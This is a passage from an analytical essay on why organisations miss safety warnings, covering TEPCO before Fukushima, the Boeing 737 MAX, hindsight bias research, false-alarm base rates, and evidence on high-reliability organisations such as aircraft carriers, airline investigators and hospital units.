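Units 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above the reference level, so the last figure implied that the sea would flood the site. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to have the civil engineers' society examine the assumptions behind the figure. The company had built no new sea defences in response by the time the tsunami arrived.

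TEPCO did accept one unwelcome estimate, the February 2002 figure that nearly doubled the design height, and spent money responding to it. But that figure came from a method TEPCO trusted and required only changes to pumps and buildings. The company could also still say that its plant could withstand a wave almost twice as high as any on record. The later warnings cast doubt on this claim, and people at TEPCO repeatedly replied that the society's method was already conservative enough.

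They treated accidents abroad in a similar way. In 1999 a flood cut off power at Le Blayais in France. TEPCO's staff checked whether the cause could arise in Japan and decided that Japanese plants already allowed for the worst waves, but they did not ask what would happen if a flood did get in. In 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost all power after a line fault and a generator failure. TEPCO reported that this was very unlikely at its own plants "because inspections and maintenance are appropriately performed". Japan's regulators accepted the answer.

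That sentence is about as close as the record comes to showing that TEPCO's picture of itself affected which warnings it took seriously. Its staff cited the quality of their own maintenance as a reason not to study the consequences of losing power. They could have studied those consequences without first deciding whether a loss of power was likely.

TEPCO later gave a different account of its motives. A paper its reform task force presented in October 2012 described a "latent fear" that acknowledging the need for better protection against severe accidents would force the company to shut plants until that protection was in place (TEPCO, 2012). It also described fears of lawsuits, local anxiety and giving momentum to the anti-nuclear movement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* (2012) reported that this was the first time the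 company had acknowledged it could have avoided the crisis.

Ordinary cost explains much of this. According to the 2013 plan, senior managers saw capacity factor, the share of a plant's possible output that it actually produces, as a main management challenge and gave the related work much of the budget. Safety already seemed good enough to them, so improving it seemed too expensive. Japan's electricity companies jointly opposed making severe-accident measures compulsory, partly because admitting that the measures were necessary might help residents who were suing to have another company's plant permit revoked.

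But how much admitting a risk would hurt TEPCO depended on what it had already told the public. A company that has said its plant may have weaknesses, and that it keeps looking for them, can build a higher wall without embarrassment. TEPCO had presented its plants as sufficiently safe, which made safety work harder because each improvement could look like an admission that they were not. The harm from admitting a risk therefore came at least partly from TEPCO's identity, in the sense of what it officially claimed to be, so it is hard to treat identity and that harm as rival explanations.

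Whether TEPCO's staff believed the claim seems to have depended on their job. According to the October 2012 paper, the person assessing tsunamis thought 5.7 metres already included a generous margin and did not realise that water above the site's ground level would lead directly to a severe accident. The managers responsible for equipment took the figure as given, and the Risk Management Committee discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the plant's licence. These responses can be explained without supposing that anyone was defending a self-image. The assessor was mistaken, the equipment managers were following a division of labour like those Vaughan described, and the committee was thinking about regulators.

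TEPCO's confession also calls for some caution, because the company had a reason to describe its former self as arrogant and overconfident, as the 2013 plan does. Critics had called its first accident report, in June 2012, self-justifying from beginning to end. TEPCO then set up the task force under a monitoring committee that included outside experts, who expected evidence of a change in attitude. Its admissions about lawsuits and shutdowns are more persuasive because they were more damaging.

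### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers did raise the fault involved in both 737 MAX crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017 with new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could trigger it repeatedly. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

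In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues by e-mail whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In 2016, after Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful, the aircraft's chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague that it was "running rampant" in the simulator. According to AirInsight (2020), the US House transport committee concluded that Boeing had either inadequately addressed such concerns or dismissed them.

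After the Lion Air crash, Boeing began redesigning the software and sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots to use an existing checklist if a sensor gave a false reading. In late November it assured the public that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

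One can interpret this in terms of identity. Boeing had built successful airliners for decades and expected competent pilots to cope with a malfunction. People who believed this could see the first crash as a failure by the crew or the airline and respond with a reminder about the checklist. The assumption about pilots persisted after both the simulator test and the crash.

Money explains more of the record than self-image does. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In 2013 employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training, and decided to describe it to outsiders as an extension of an existing one. JURIST lists production pressures and a "culture of concealment" among the House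 committee's five themes. People who conceal something have usually noticed it and understood at least why others would care, so concealment is evidence against the idea that their self-image kept them from seeing it.

Many critics argue that Boeing ignored warnings because its engineering identity had become too weak. They say that after merging with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, the company stopped being led by engineers and came to be run according to financial targets. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) has a section on the merger called "Merging Companies – Changing Cultures". The view that pride blinded Boeing implies instead that the same identity was too strong. Both could be true of different people in a company of that size, but identity doesn't explain much if it accounts equally well for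 missed warnings in a proud company and a demoralised one.

FAA staff had no reason to protect Boeing's self-image and had their own estimate of 15 crashes, yet they too decided that the MAX could fly until the fix was ready. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House report found that the FAA had missed its own opportunities to change the aircraft's direction. The agency relied heavily on Boeing for information, so its judgement was not fully independent. Still, two organisations with different identities made much the same decision, which suggests that Boeing's identity was not essential to it.

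### How to tell identity from cost

The warnings that most threaten an organisation's self-image tend to be the most expensive to act on, so it is often hard to tell whether managers resist them because of identity or cost. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare warnings that differ in one respect and match in the other. If managers accept a costly repair to a worn part but resist an equally costly repair that implies a bad design, identity is the better explanation. If they resist both, cost is enough to explain their resistance. TEPCO's case does not provide this comparison, because protecting the plant against a 15.7-metre wave would have cost far more than raising its pumps after it accepted the 2002 estimate.

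Reading about a foreign accident costs little, so a company that worries only about money should still want to know what happened, if only to estimate its own exposure. TEPCO's neglect of such information is therefore some evidence that its picture of itself affected which warnings it heeded, though in its 2013 plan the company also blamed workload and the fear that studying a risk would create an obligation to fix it. TEPCO staff who visited American plants did not notice the protective measures that the US regulator had ordered after the attacks of September 2001, including some that would have helped at Fukushima. The company says its staff did not think terrorism would happen in Japan, which could be a belief about their country rather than about TEPCO.

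Private records are probably the most useful evidence. People who reassure the public while worrying among themselves are protecting money, careers or reputation. If they are equally confident in private, they may be honestly wrong, and identity is one possible reason. Another test is whether they still resist when someone else offers to pay or promises not to punish them. Money and fear should then matter less, so continued resistance would need another explanation. Neither company's record includes such an offer.

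On the present evidence, TEPCO's picture of itself helps to explain why safety improvements were embarrassing and why staff asked so little about the consequences of a flood. Boeing's explains less, because cost and schedule pressures account for most of what people did there, and several of them had clearly seen the problem.

### When a safety identity helps, and when it reassures

If members see finding faults as part of who they are, a warning no longer threatens their identity. In the 1950s a Redstone rocket went out of control, and an engineer told Wernher von Braun, who led the programme, that he might have caused a short circuit while preparing it for launch. He was right, and his admission saved the team from redesigning parts that worked. Von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. He treated the admission of error as good engineering, but the champagne was also a reward, so even here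 identity is hard to separate from incentives.

After Mann Gulch, according to Weick, the Forest Service came to insist that crew safety take precedence over putting out the fire, and it taught the escape fire as a tactic. Under that rule, a crew that retreats is still doing its job. In August 1985, the Butte fire in Idaho, burning in dense forest, trapped 73 firefighters. They went to clearings larger than football fields that crews had prepared in advance and lay under reflective shelters for one to two hours. They were badly frightened, but Rothermel reports that nobody tried to run, and none of them died. They also had radios, equipment, survival training and a large organisation around them, which the men at Mann Gulch lacked, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much a different view of the job contributed.

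An organisation's belief that it is careful about safety becomes dangerous when its people treat that belief as evidence that they are safe. In 2013, TEPCO concluded that its nuclear staff had assumed "safety was already guaranteed". After a scandal in 2002 over hidden facts, the company had reorganised its plants, and the group that oversaw reactor safety at the site lost that function when managers divided its work between two other groups. The company also expanded its quality assurance, and staff had to produce so many documents to prove they followed procedures that they had less capacity to propose improvements. TEPCO was gathering more evidence that it was careful while becoming less able to act on a hazard. AI developers who think of themselves as unusually careful could make the same mistake.

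In 1993 Weick suggested an "attitude of wisdom", in which people act on what they know while doubting that it is complete. He thought overconfident people lose their curiosity because they feel they already know enough, and overcautious people lose it because they fear what they might learn. Brown and Starkey also recommended this attitude, along with open discussion of what the organisation might become. The attitude is difficult to put into practice, because an organisation can easily replace a slogan about confidence with one about humility.

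In its 2013 reform plan, TEPCO adopted the official position that "there is no absolute safety" in nuclear power, which should make it easier for staff to report a weakness without contradicting their employer. TEPCO also created a safety oversight office that reports directly to the board and draws on outside experts, so that people less attached to the company's self-image can examine its decisions. But in the October 2012 paper, TEPCO had already said it wished to have the world's highest level of safety awareness. An employee who believed the company had reached that goal would have a new reason to discount warnings.

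## Were the warnings really visible before the disaster?

In 2008 a trial calculation at TEPCO produced a tsunami height of 15.7 metres, but the company also had estimates below six metres from a method it trusted. The higher figure has looked like an unmistakable warning since March 2011, but people who study the accident today already know which figure to look for.

The main objection to using accidents to learn about warnings is that many "missed" warnings may never have been recognisable as warnings. Investigators begin with the outcome and trace it back to the cues that preceded it, but the people involved met those cues mixed in with many others that led nowhere. If the objection holds in general, there are fewer missed warnings for commitment, routines, past success and identity to explain.

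### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) examined why Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941 came as a surprise even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. She distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of incomplete and conflicting information around them. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some intelligence identified Pearl Harbor as a possible target, but other reports suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

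Noise can be accurate. Japan attacked the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor, so an officer who had prepared for that attack would have been right and still been surprised by the one on Hawaii. Wohlstetter wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, the same signal is compatible with several outcomes.

People also struggle to agree in advance on what would count as a clear warning. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, describes a meeting at which military planners tried to define an unmistakable sign of coming war. Each officer offered a definition and the others disputed it. After more than 90 minutes they were no closer to agreement and, if anything, further from it.

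Industrial organisations have the same problem, along with some others. Tamuz (2004), in *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, points out that accidents are too rare to provide much data and too damaging to learn from by trial and error. Redundant layers of protection can also hide signs of danger. On the space shuttle, for example, the failure of the first O-ring looked less serious because the backup held.

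### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias*, a later book chapter, that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him. He wanted to demonstrate the bias separately from the learning that can come from knowing what happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments.

In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, followed by four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group did not learn how the event ended. The other four each read an extra sentence that gave a different one of the outcomes as the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

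In Fischhoff's study, students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while students who believed the British had won gave them 57 per cent. The corresponding estimates for a Gurkha victory were 21 and 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Each event had four possible outcomes, so an outcome with a one-in-four chance typically came to look slightly more likely than one in three. Very few students thought the outcome had been certain.

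The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" got 5.8 from students who thought the British had won, 4.1 from those who thought the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 from those who did not know who had won. This is more troubling for research on missed warnings than the change in probabilities, because an investigator who picks the relevant cues out of a file makes the same kind of judgement.

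Raising an estimate after learning the outcome is not always a mistake, since an event's occurrence is some evidence that it was likely. Fischhoff's other two experiments address this by asking what people would have thought without knowing the outcome. In the second, 80 students who had read an outcome were asked to answer as if they had not. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who did not know it. In the third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, a task close to an accident investigator's job of judging what an operator could have foreseen. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

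Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public replication record, lists a 2021 success, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and failures from 2024 and 2025. Given that success and the large body of other research on hindsight bias, the bias is probably real, but Fischhoff's figures are a poor guide to its size in any particular inquiry. His students spent half an hour or less on their questionnaires. Investigators have months and far more expertise, which may protect them, but they also have thousands of documents in which to find cues that fit the known outcome.

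### How many alarms are true

Even a good reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if serious accidents are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000 anomaly reports a year, and two of them precede a serious accident. Its reviewers flag 90 per cent of the reports that precede an accident and 5 per cent of the rest. These invented numbers give the following yearly averages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
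|---|---|---|---|
| Precedes a serious accident | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| All reports | 51.7 | 948.3 | 1,000 |

The predictive value of an alarm is the share of alarms that are true. Here it is 1.8 ÷ 51.7, or about 3.5 per cent, so the reviewers raise about 28 false alarms for every true one. After an accident, an inquiry will usually find the flagged report that preceded it, and can truthfully write that someone had warned the company. But the staff who received that report also received about 50 other flagged reports that year, nearly all of them false alarms.

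A low predictive value does not by itself justify ignoring alarms. Suppose the company pauses work whenever a reviewer flags a report, and a pause always prevents the accident. On average, pausing saves money if a pause costs less than 3.5 per cent as much as an accident. If a pause costs $1 million and an accident costs $1 billion, it would be reckless to ignore the alarms even though almost all are false, because pausing for all 52 costs $52 million a year and prevents $1.8 billion of losses.

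If each pause costs $50 million, the same policy costs about $2.6 billion a year to prevent $1.8 billion of losses, so pausing every time is no longer worthwhile. If a pause prevents the accident only half the time, pausing is worthwhile only when the accident costs more than about 57 times as much as a pause. This calculation also leaves out the fact that people stop taking alarms seriously when false ones are frequent. According to History News Network, earlier indications of an attack before Pearl Harbor had come to nothing and lowered America's guard.

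When a pause is too expensive, a smaller check may be enough, such as the pictures of Columbia that engineers asked for. Suppose a second reviewer looks only at the flagged reports, uses different evidence, and is as accurate as the first. About four reports a year then pass both reviews, so the company pauses four times a year instead of 52, and about 39 per cent of those reports are true. However, the second review wrongly dismisses about one true alarm every five or six years, and it takes time, which may be short. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes this choice for an intelligence analyst, who can alert a decision-maker now or wait for more information. The right choice depends on the signals so far, how likely an attack seemed beforehand, and how fast the crisis is developing.

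### The organisations nobody investigates

Hindsight affects how investigators interpret a case, and they also see a biased sample of cases. Disasters lead to inquiries, but investigators rarely study organisations that ignore similar signs and come to no harm. Successful warnings also go unnoticed. Cynthia Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that it is rarely possible to prove that good forecasting averted a disaster, and that "a non-event attracts no attention".

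*The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024), a blog post, compares incident investigation to a lottery that nobody wants to win but everyone in the organisation must enter each week. The organisation studies how past winners chose their numbers and warns everyone else against doing the same. Statisticians call studying only the winners "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain.

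A second invented example shows how misleading it can be to look only at failures. Of 100 refineries, 90 have a backlog of overdue maintenance. Ten refineries explode, and inquiries find a backlog at nine of them. The backlog makes no difference, because the explosion rate is 10 per cent both with a backlog (nine of 90) and without one (one of ten). But to someone who studies only the ten explosions, nine backlogs look like strong evidence that backlogs are dangerous. NASA's managers made the same kind of error when they compared temperatures only across the flights with damaged O-rings.

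The problem applies to broad explanations as well as single warnings. Inquiries often blame an organisation's poor safety culture, meaning its shared attitudes and habits about safety. But Strauch (2015), who worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that few studies had established a link between safety culture and operational safety, and noted criticism of the questionnaires used to measure safety culture. If many companies without accidents have equally poor cultures, finding a poor culture after an accident explains little.

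Political scientists have had a similar argument about studying only countries that had revolutions or wars. Collier and Mahoney describe the critique of this practice as persuasive but report that some scholars urge caution in applying it to case studies. They also note the view that random sampling may create as many problems as it solves. Disasters are so rare that a random sample of refineries would probably include none that had one.

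Choosing cases because they ended in disaster weakens some claims more than others. A single case can show what information particular people had and what they did with it, but not how often an ignored anomaly leads to disaster, or whether organisations that have accidents ignore more anomalies than others do. For example, Ham received Austin's e-mail about the leading-edge panels, and that is true however many similar e-mails other managers have safely ignored.

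### Inquiries make sense of events too

Most of what outsiders know about a disaster comes from an official inquiry, whose members also engage in sensemaking. They have to turn incomplete evidence into a plausible account for people who want to know who was responsible and whether it could happen again.

In a 1993 article on a gas pipeline explosion, Gephart examined how people talked about the disaster afterwards. They talked mainly about responsibility, risk and safety, and favoured words and phrases already common in the organisation. They also openly avoided "blaming" anyone. If witnesses describe an accident in their employer's vocabulary, an inquiry that relies on their accounts may adopt the employer's categories.

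*Making Sense of Inquiry Sensemaking* (Brown, 2000) analysed the official report on a nurse's attacks on children at a hospital in Grantham, England. Brown argued that the report took the politics out of the event, defended the medical profession and other institutions, and eased readers' anxiety with what he called "fantasies of omnipotence and control". He extended the argument in *Authoritative sensemaking in a public inquiry report* (2004), about the Cullen Report on the Piper Alpha oil platform, where 167 men died in 1988. He argued that inquiry reports follow strict conventions, which lend authority to one version of events and impose it on readers.

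If Brown is right about the need for reassurance, a missed warning is a more attractive finding than that nobody could reasonably have known. It implies that someone could have prevented the disaster and that more attention will prevent the next one. Investigators' theories can also encourage such findings. James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model represents an organisation's defences as slices with holes, some of which are latent conditions that managers created long before the accident. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (2021) argues that overzealous use of the model has produced "an illusion of management responsibility for all errors". It accepts that managers very often are responsible for major accidents, but says that in other cases investigators have forced the facts to fit the model.

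Hindsight bias also appears in written accounts. Meuer (2022) takes it as established that some Wikipedia articles show this bias, and used 40 real articles and experiments with 720 participants to study what affects it. One suspected influence was how strongly an event makes people want an explanation, and disasters do this more strongly than most events.

None of this shows that a particular inquiry was wrong. Brown analysed how the reports persuade their readers, and a persuasive report may also be accurate. To prove a report wrong, a critic would have to compare it with other evidence, which inquiries often help to make public. Vaughan used documents from before the Challenger accident to dispute the popular view that managers had knowingly gambled. The documents from an inquiry therefore deserve more trust than its account of what happened.

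### Evidence that does not depend on hindsight

Records from before an accident are the most direct reply to the objection, because memory is unreliable even when witnesses are honest. In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's coming trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not.

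Leon Ray called the booster joint "unacceptable" in 1977, before Challenger was lost, and the Boeing pilot judged the simulated fault catastrophic in 2012, before the crashes. Hindsight could not have influenced either judgement, but it can influence which records an investigator chooses to quote. Readers cannot tell from one alarming memo how many equally alarming memos concerned parts that never failed. NASA had thousands of hazards in its most critical categories, and most of them never destroyed a shuttle.

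Repeated warnings from independent people are harder to dismiss. In the example of the 1,000 reports, agreement from a second reviewer raised the chance that an alarm was true from 3.5 to 39 per cent, and agreement from a third would raise it to 92 per cent. These figures hold only if the reviewers do not share evidence or assumptions. Two of the three requests for pictures of Columbia came from people on the same assessment team, so the three requests were weaker evidence than requests from three separate groups would have been.

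Comparing the period before a disaster with uneventful periods, or with similar organisations, addresses selection bias as well as hindsight bias. SHP Online, a British safety magazine, reports that in five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, babies who had open-heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary died at roughly double the rate elsewhere in England. One year's figures would have proved little, because a small unit can have a bad year by chance or treat sicker patients. Five bad years were much harder to explain in these ways. People were already asking about the death rate at the time, but the hospital ignored those who raised concerns.

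Comparing a disaster with earlier, uneventful operations can also weaken the claim that a warning sign predicted it. At Texas City, pressure in the tower had at least doubled in eight of the 16 previous start-ups without an explosion. High pressure was a good reason to investigate the tower, but it did little to distinguish the fatal start-up from the others, so it was a poor basis for predicting a disaster that day.

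Researchers can also avoid hindsight by collecting evidence before the outcome is known, as Christianson did when she filmed medical teams in a simulation. Occasionally a real organisation has an accident after researchers have studied it in normal operation. In one such case, many of the changes they had identified contributed strongly to the accident, although the researchers had described these changes in less detail than an investigation could afterwards. This suggests that people can sometimes see where trouble is building without being able to predict what form it will take.

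Inquiries could also use Fischhoff's method by giving experienced engineers a set of old anomaly reports, one of which preceded an accident, without telling them which one. If most of them picked it out, the claim that the warning was visible would be much stronger. If they chose more or less at random, the inquiry should not blame the original staff for missing it.

### A test for a missed warning

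Five questions help in judging any claim that an organisation missed a warning, whether it ran a refinery or, like OpenAI, develops AI.

1. *Does a record from before the failure contain the warning?* Later testimony is weaker evidence, even from honest witnesses.
2. *Did it reach someone who could act on it?* If it did not, the failure was in passing it on or putting it together, and the decision-makers may not have ignored anything.
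3. *How many similar reports came to nothing?* The comparison should include quiet periods and similar organisations.
4. *Did people with separate evidence raise the same concern?* Several colleagues repeating one analysis count as one source.
5. *Would acting have been worthwhile on what people knew then?* The cost of a check or a pause should be set against the harm, multiplied by how likely it seemed at the time.

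Engineers recorded their concern about Columbia while it was still in orbit, and Austin's warning reached the manager in charge. This evidence may support the claim that managers should have looked for damage, since looking would have taken little effort. It is too strong to say they should have known the wing was broken, because earlier foam losses had not destroyed a shuttle.

The pressure gauge at Bhopal is a weaker case because accounts disagree about when its reading became unusual. If it was at 11 p.m., it is fair to criticise staff for not walking to the tank to check, but not for failing to see from the gauge alone that a disaster had begun. If it was only after midnight, the gauge gave no useful warning.

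## Do high-reliability organisations notice trouble sooner?

Accident inquiries work backwards from a disaster. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, instead went to watch organisations that did complicated, dangerous work every day and seldom had a serious accident. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. If their staff catch early warning signs that other people miss, their habits may be worth copying.

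### The Berkeley field studies

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, named three organisations under study: the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers later added nuclear power plants. The team followed the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

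Aircraft carriers puzzled Rochlin and colleagues most. Grid operators and air traffic controllers emphasised long training, careful selection and stable teams, but a carrier had a young crew and replaced half its officers each year and almost everyone within about 40 months. The researchers came to think that this turnover helped as well as hurt. Nearly everyone on board was teaching one job while learning another. New officers questioned habits that long-serving chief petty officers defended, so the crew kept re-examining its procedures. The researchers suspected that a stable civilian workplace lets people become careless.

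Their best example of catching errors was the arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands. For every landing, crews set four engines by hand to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship listened as the settings were read out and repeated. Experienced listeners listened for anything that departed from the usual pattern, rather than following every word, and reacted almost at once. In April 1987 Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing, after roughly a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

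That run of 250,000 landings is much longer than the shuttle's 24 flights. If every landing carried the same risk, 250,000 without such a loss would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate worse than about one in 83,000. But the record does not show how the crew achieved this. The Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody could tell how often the listeners had caught an error or how close to the landing they caught it.

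### Five practices

In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) turned from the structure of these organisations to what their members do from moment to moment. They grouped five practices under the name "collective mindfulness". The table pairs definitions of these practices from *The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) with behaviour that Rochlin and colleagues described on the carriers.

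| Practice | What it means | What happened on the carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staying wary of unexpected events and discussing in advance what could go wrong | Written procedures served as a record of past errors, ruling out actions that had ended badly |
| Reluctance to simplify | Questioning accepted explanations to get a fuller picture | New officers and old chiefs argued over the details of standard procedures |
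| Sensitivity to operations | Constantly sharing information about how the work is going | Up to a dozen people monitored the arresting-gear settings |
| Commitment to resilience | Being able to detect and contain errors before they do serious harm | Each task in the ship's combat centre had a backup elsewhere on the ship or in its battle group |
| Deference to expertise | Letting decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank | The lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw good reason |

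The team recorded this behaviour 12 years before the practices had names, and some of it would fit more than one row. The sailor who halts a landing may simply be the person nearest the problem. Still, the rule he followed is the sharpest contrast with NASA's handling of Columbia. He could halt a landing without first proving danger. Superiors might review or even criticise his decision, but they did not punish him for being wrong, and they often praised him publicly when he was right. By contrast, Rodney Rocha, who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, thought he needed his managers' support even to ask for them.

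People listening for departures from a pattern can catch them only if they know the pattern well. A carrier crew repeats the same landing sequence hundreds of times a day, so a wrong number stands out. The Deepwater Horizon crew had never calculated what pressures to expect from their test, so adding more listeners without those figures would not have helped much.

### What a minor event means to an airline investigator

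Airline safety investigators have days or months to react to a problem, while people on a flight deck have seconds. The investigators work from short written reports of events that mostly ended well. For *Interrogating the Unknown*, Macrae (2007) spent three years studying how they decide which reports matter. He interviewed and observed ten investigators at a large British airline that received about 9,000 reports a year, and sat beside them as they assessed 464 of the reports. He also interviewed 16 investigators at six other airlines and safety agencies.

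The investigators gave each report a risk rating to mark where the airline's knowledge might be wrong, not to measure how likely an accident was. Even when an event had done no harm, they wanted to know whether they could explain how it had happened. One of them said that scoring the same event differently a year later was not inconsistent, because their knowledge had changed. They also worried when few reports came in, because staff might have stopped telling them about problems.

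Macrae found four ways in which they came to doubt that they understood something:

1. *Connecting it to a past accident.* A crew distracted by a suspected wiper fault landed in the wet with the automatic throttle still on and used nearly the whole runway. An investigator called it "a bit of a QF1", after another airline's flight that had run off the end of a runway in heavy rain.
2. *Finding a pattern.* One crew was slow to disconnect the throttle, another rolled slightly over a stop line, a third briefly forgot to change an altimeter setting and a fourth flew a manoeuvre too slowly. An investigator suspected that distraction linked all four. Two similar events were enough for investigators to speak of a trend.
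3. *Sensing a discrepancy.* After an engine warning stopped a take-off, engineers told the crew to run the engine twice on the ground and then leave if all was well. An investigator thought other checks should have come first. He telephoned the airline's engine specialists, who were not happy about the advice either.
4. *Seeing something new.* Flight controls sometimes stiffened briefly at cruising height. De-icing fluid had dried in crevices of the aircraft, soaked up moisture on humid days and then frozen. The whole industry turned out to have the problem.

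NASA's managers had treated familiar foam strikes as safe. The airline's investigators took a repeated event as proof that earlier fixes had failed, so they would have asked why the foam kept coming off.

Their method produces many false alarms, because anyone who sees a trend in two events will often see one that isn't there. The airline could tolerate this because the usual response was a telephone call or a request for a specialist's opinion. The investigators also quickly passed most reports as normal, and Macrae did not follow those up to see what they had missed. He did not compare accident rates either, so his study shows how careful people look for trouble but not how much they find. The habit of matching events to past accidents may also help explain why Madsen and colleagues found that airlines learned most from near misses with an obvious link to danger. The third and fourth ways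 of doubting partly protect against that bias, since neither needs an earlier accident for comparison.

### What surveys of nurses found

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from hospitals, because they have many similar units and enough errors to count. Vogus and Sutcliffe turned the five practices into a questionnaire of nine statements, such as "We talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them". They sent it to every registered nurse in 13 Catholic hospitals in the United States, and about half replied, giving 1,685 responses from 125 units. They then counted the medication errors and patient falls that staff reported over the next six months in the 94 units that supplied these figures.

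Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and falls. After adjustment for differences such as staffing and type of unit, a score one point higher was associated with about 49 per cent fewer reported medication errors (95 per cent confidence interval 36 to 60) and about 47 per cent fewer reported falls (30 to 59). A full point is a large difference, however. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), a second paper, reports a standard deviation between units of only 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. A difference of that size would correspond to about 21 per cent fewer reported medication errors.

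The second paper, which covers 78 units and apparently draws on the same survey, weakens the result. Before any adjustment, the correlation between a unit's score and its reported errors was −0.18, so the score accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. Larger units reported more errors and had lower scores. The second analysis adjusted for the number of beds, which the first did not. It estimated that, in a unit with average trust in its manager, each additional point on the score was associated with about 25 per cent fewer reported errors. The samples and models differ in other ways, so unit size may not explain the whole difference between the two estimates.

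The link between a higher score and fewer reported errors depended on trust in the manager. The published coefficients imply that where trust was one standard deviation below average, units with higher scores reported no fewer errors. Perhaps talking about mistakes helps only if a manager will act on what nurses say. But nurses also decide whether to report an error, and they may report less to a manager they distrust. Other things equal, units with more trust reported *more* medication errors in both analyses, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to report.

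Vogus and Sutcliffe acknowledge that earlier research found reporting systems caught only 5 to 15 per cent of medication errors. They reply that nurse managers whose units had more reports rated those units as less safe, so the reports probably reflect real errors. This is somewhat reassuring, but the managers may have based their ratings partly on the reports.

These findings are all correlational. The survey came before the six months of error counts, so those errors cannot have changed the nurses' answers. But the analyses did not adjust for errors before the survey, and a unit that was already safe for other reasons might have had both higher scores and fewer later errors. The questionnaire also covers what nurses do together, but not how soon anyone notices a problem. Christianson's videos of emergency teams are better evidence about timing, but the study compared teams in a simulation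 and provides little evidence about whole organisations.

Studies of hospitals that deliberately adopted the practices would be stronger evidence if they had good comparison groups. Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2020), in *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice*, reviewed such studies and found better outcomes but a low level of evidence, and called for studies with concurrent control groups. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, reviewed 11 studies published from 2016 to 2025, none of them a randomised trial. They concluded that the practices are associated with better patient safety, but they did not grade the quality of the studies.

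Studies of children's hospitals have had mixed results. In 32 hospitals that trained their staff in high-reliability practices, serious safety events fell by 32 per cent over three years, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days. The study followed the same hospitals over time, so other improvements in those years could explain some of the fall. A survey of 25 children's hospitals found no significant link between how far a hospital had developed as a high-reliability organisation and how much serious harm its patients suffered, although the hospital's safety culture score alone was significantly linked to serious harm.

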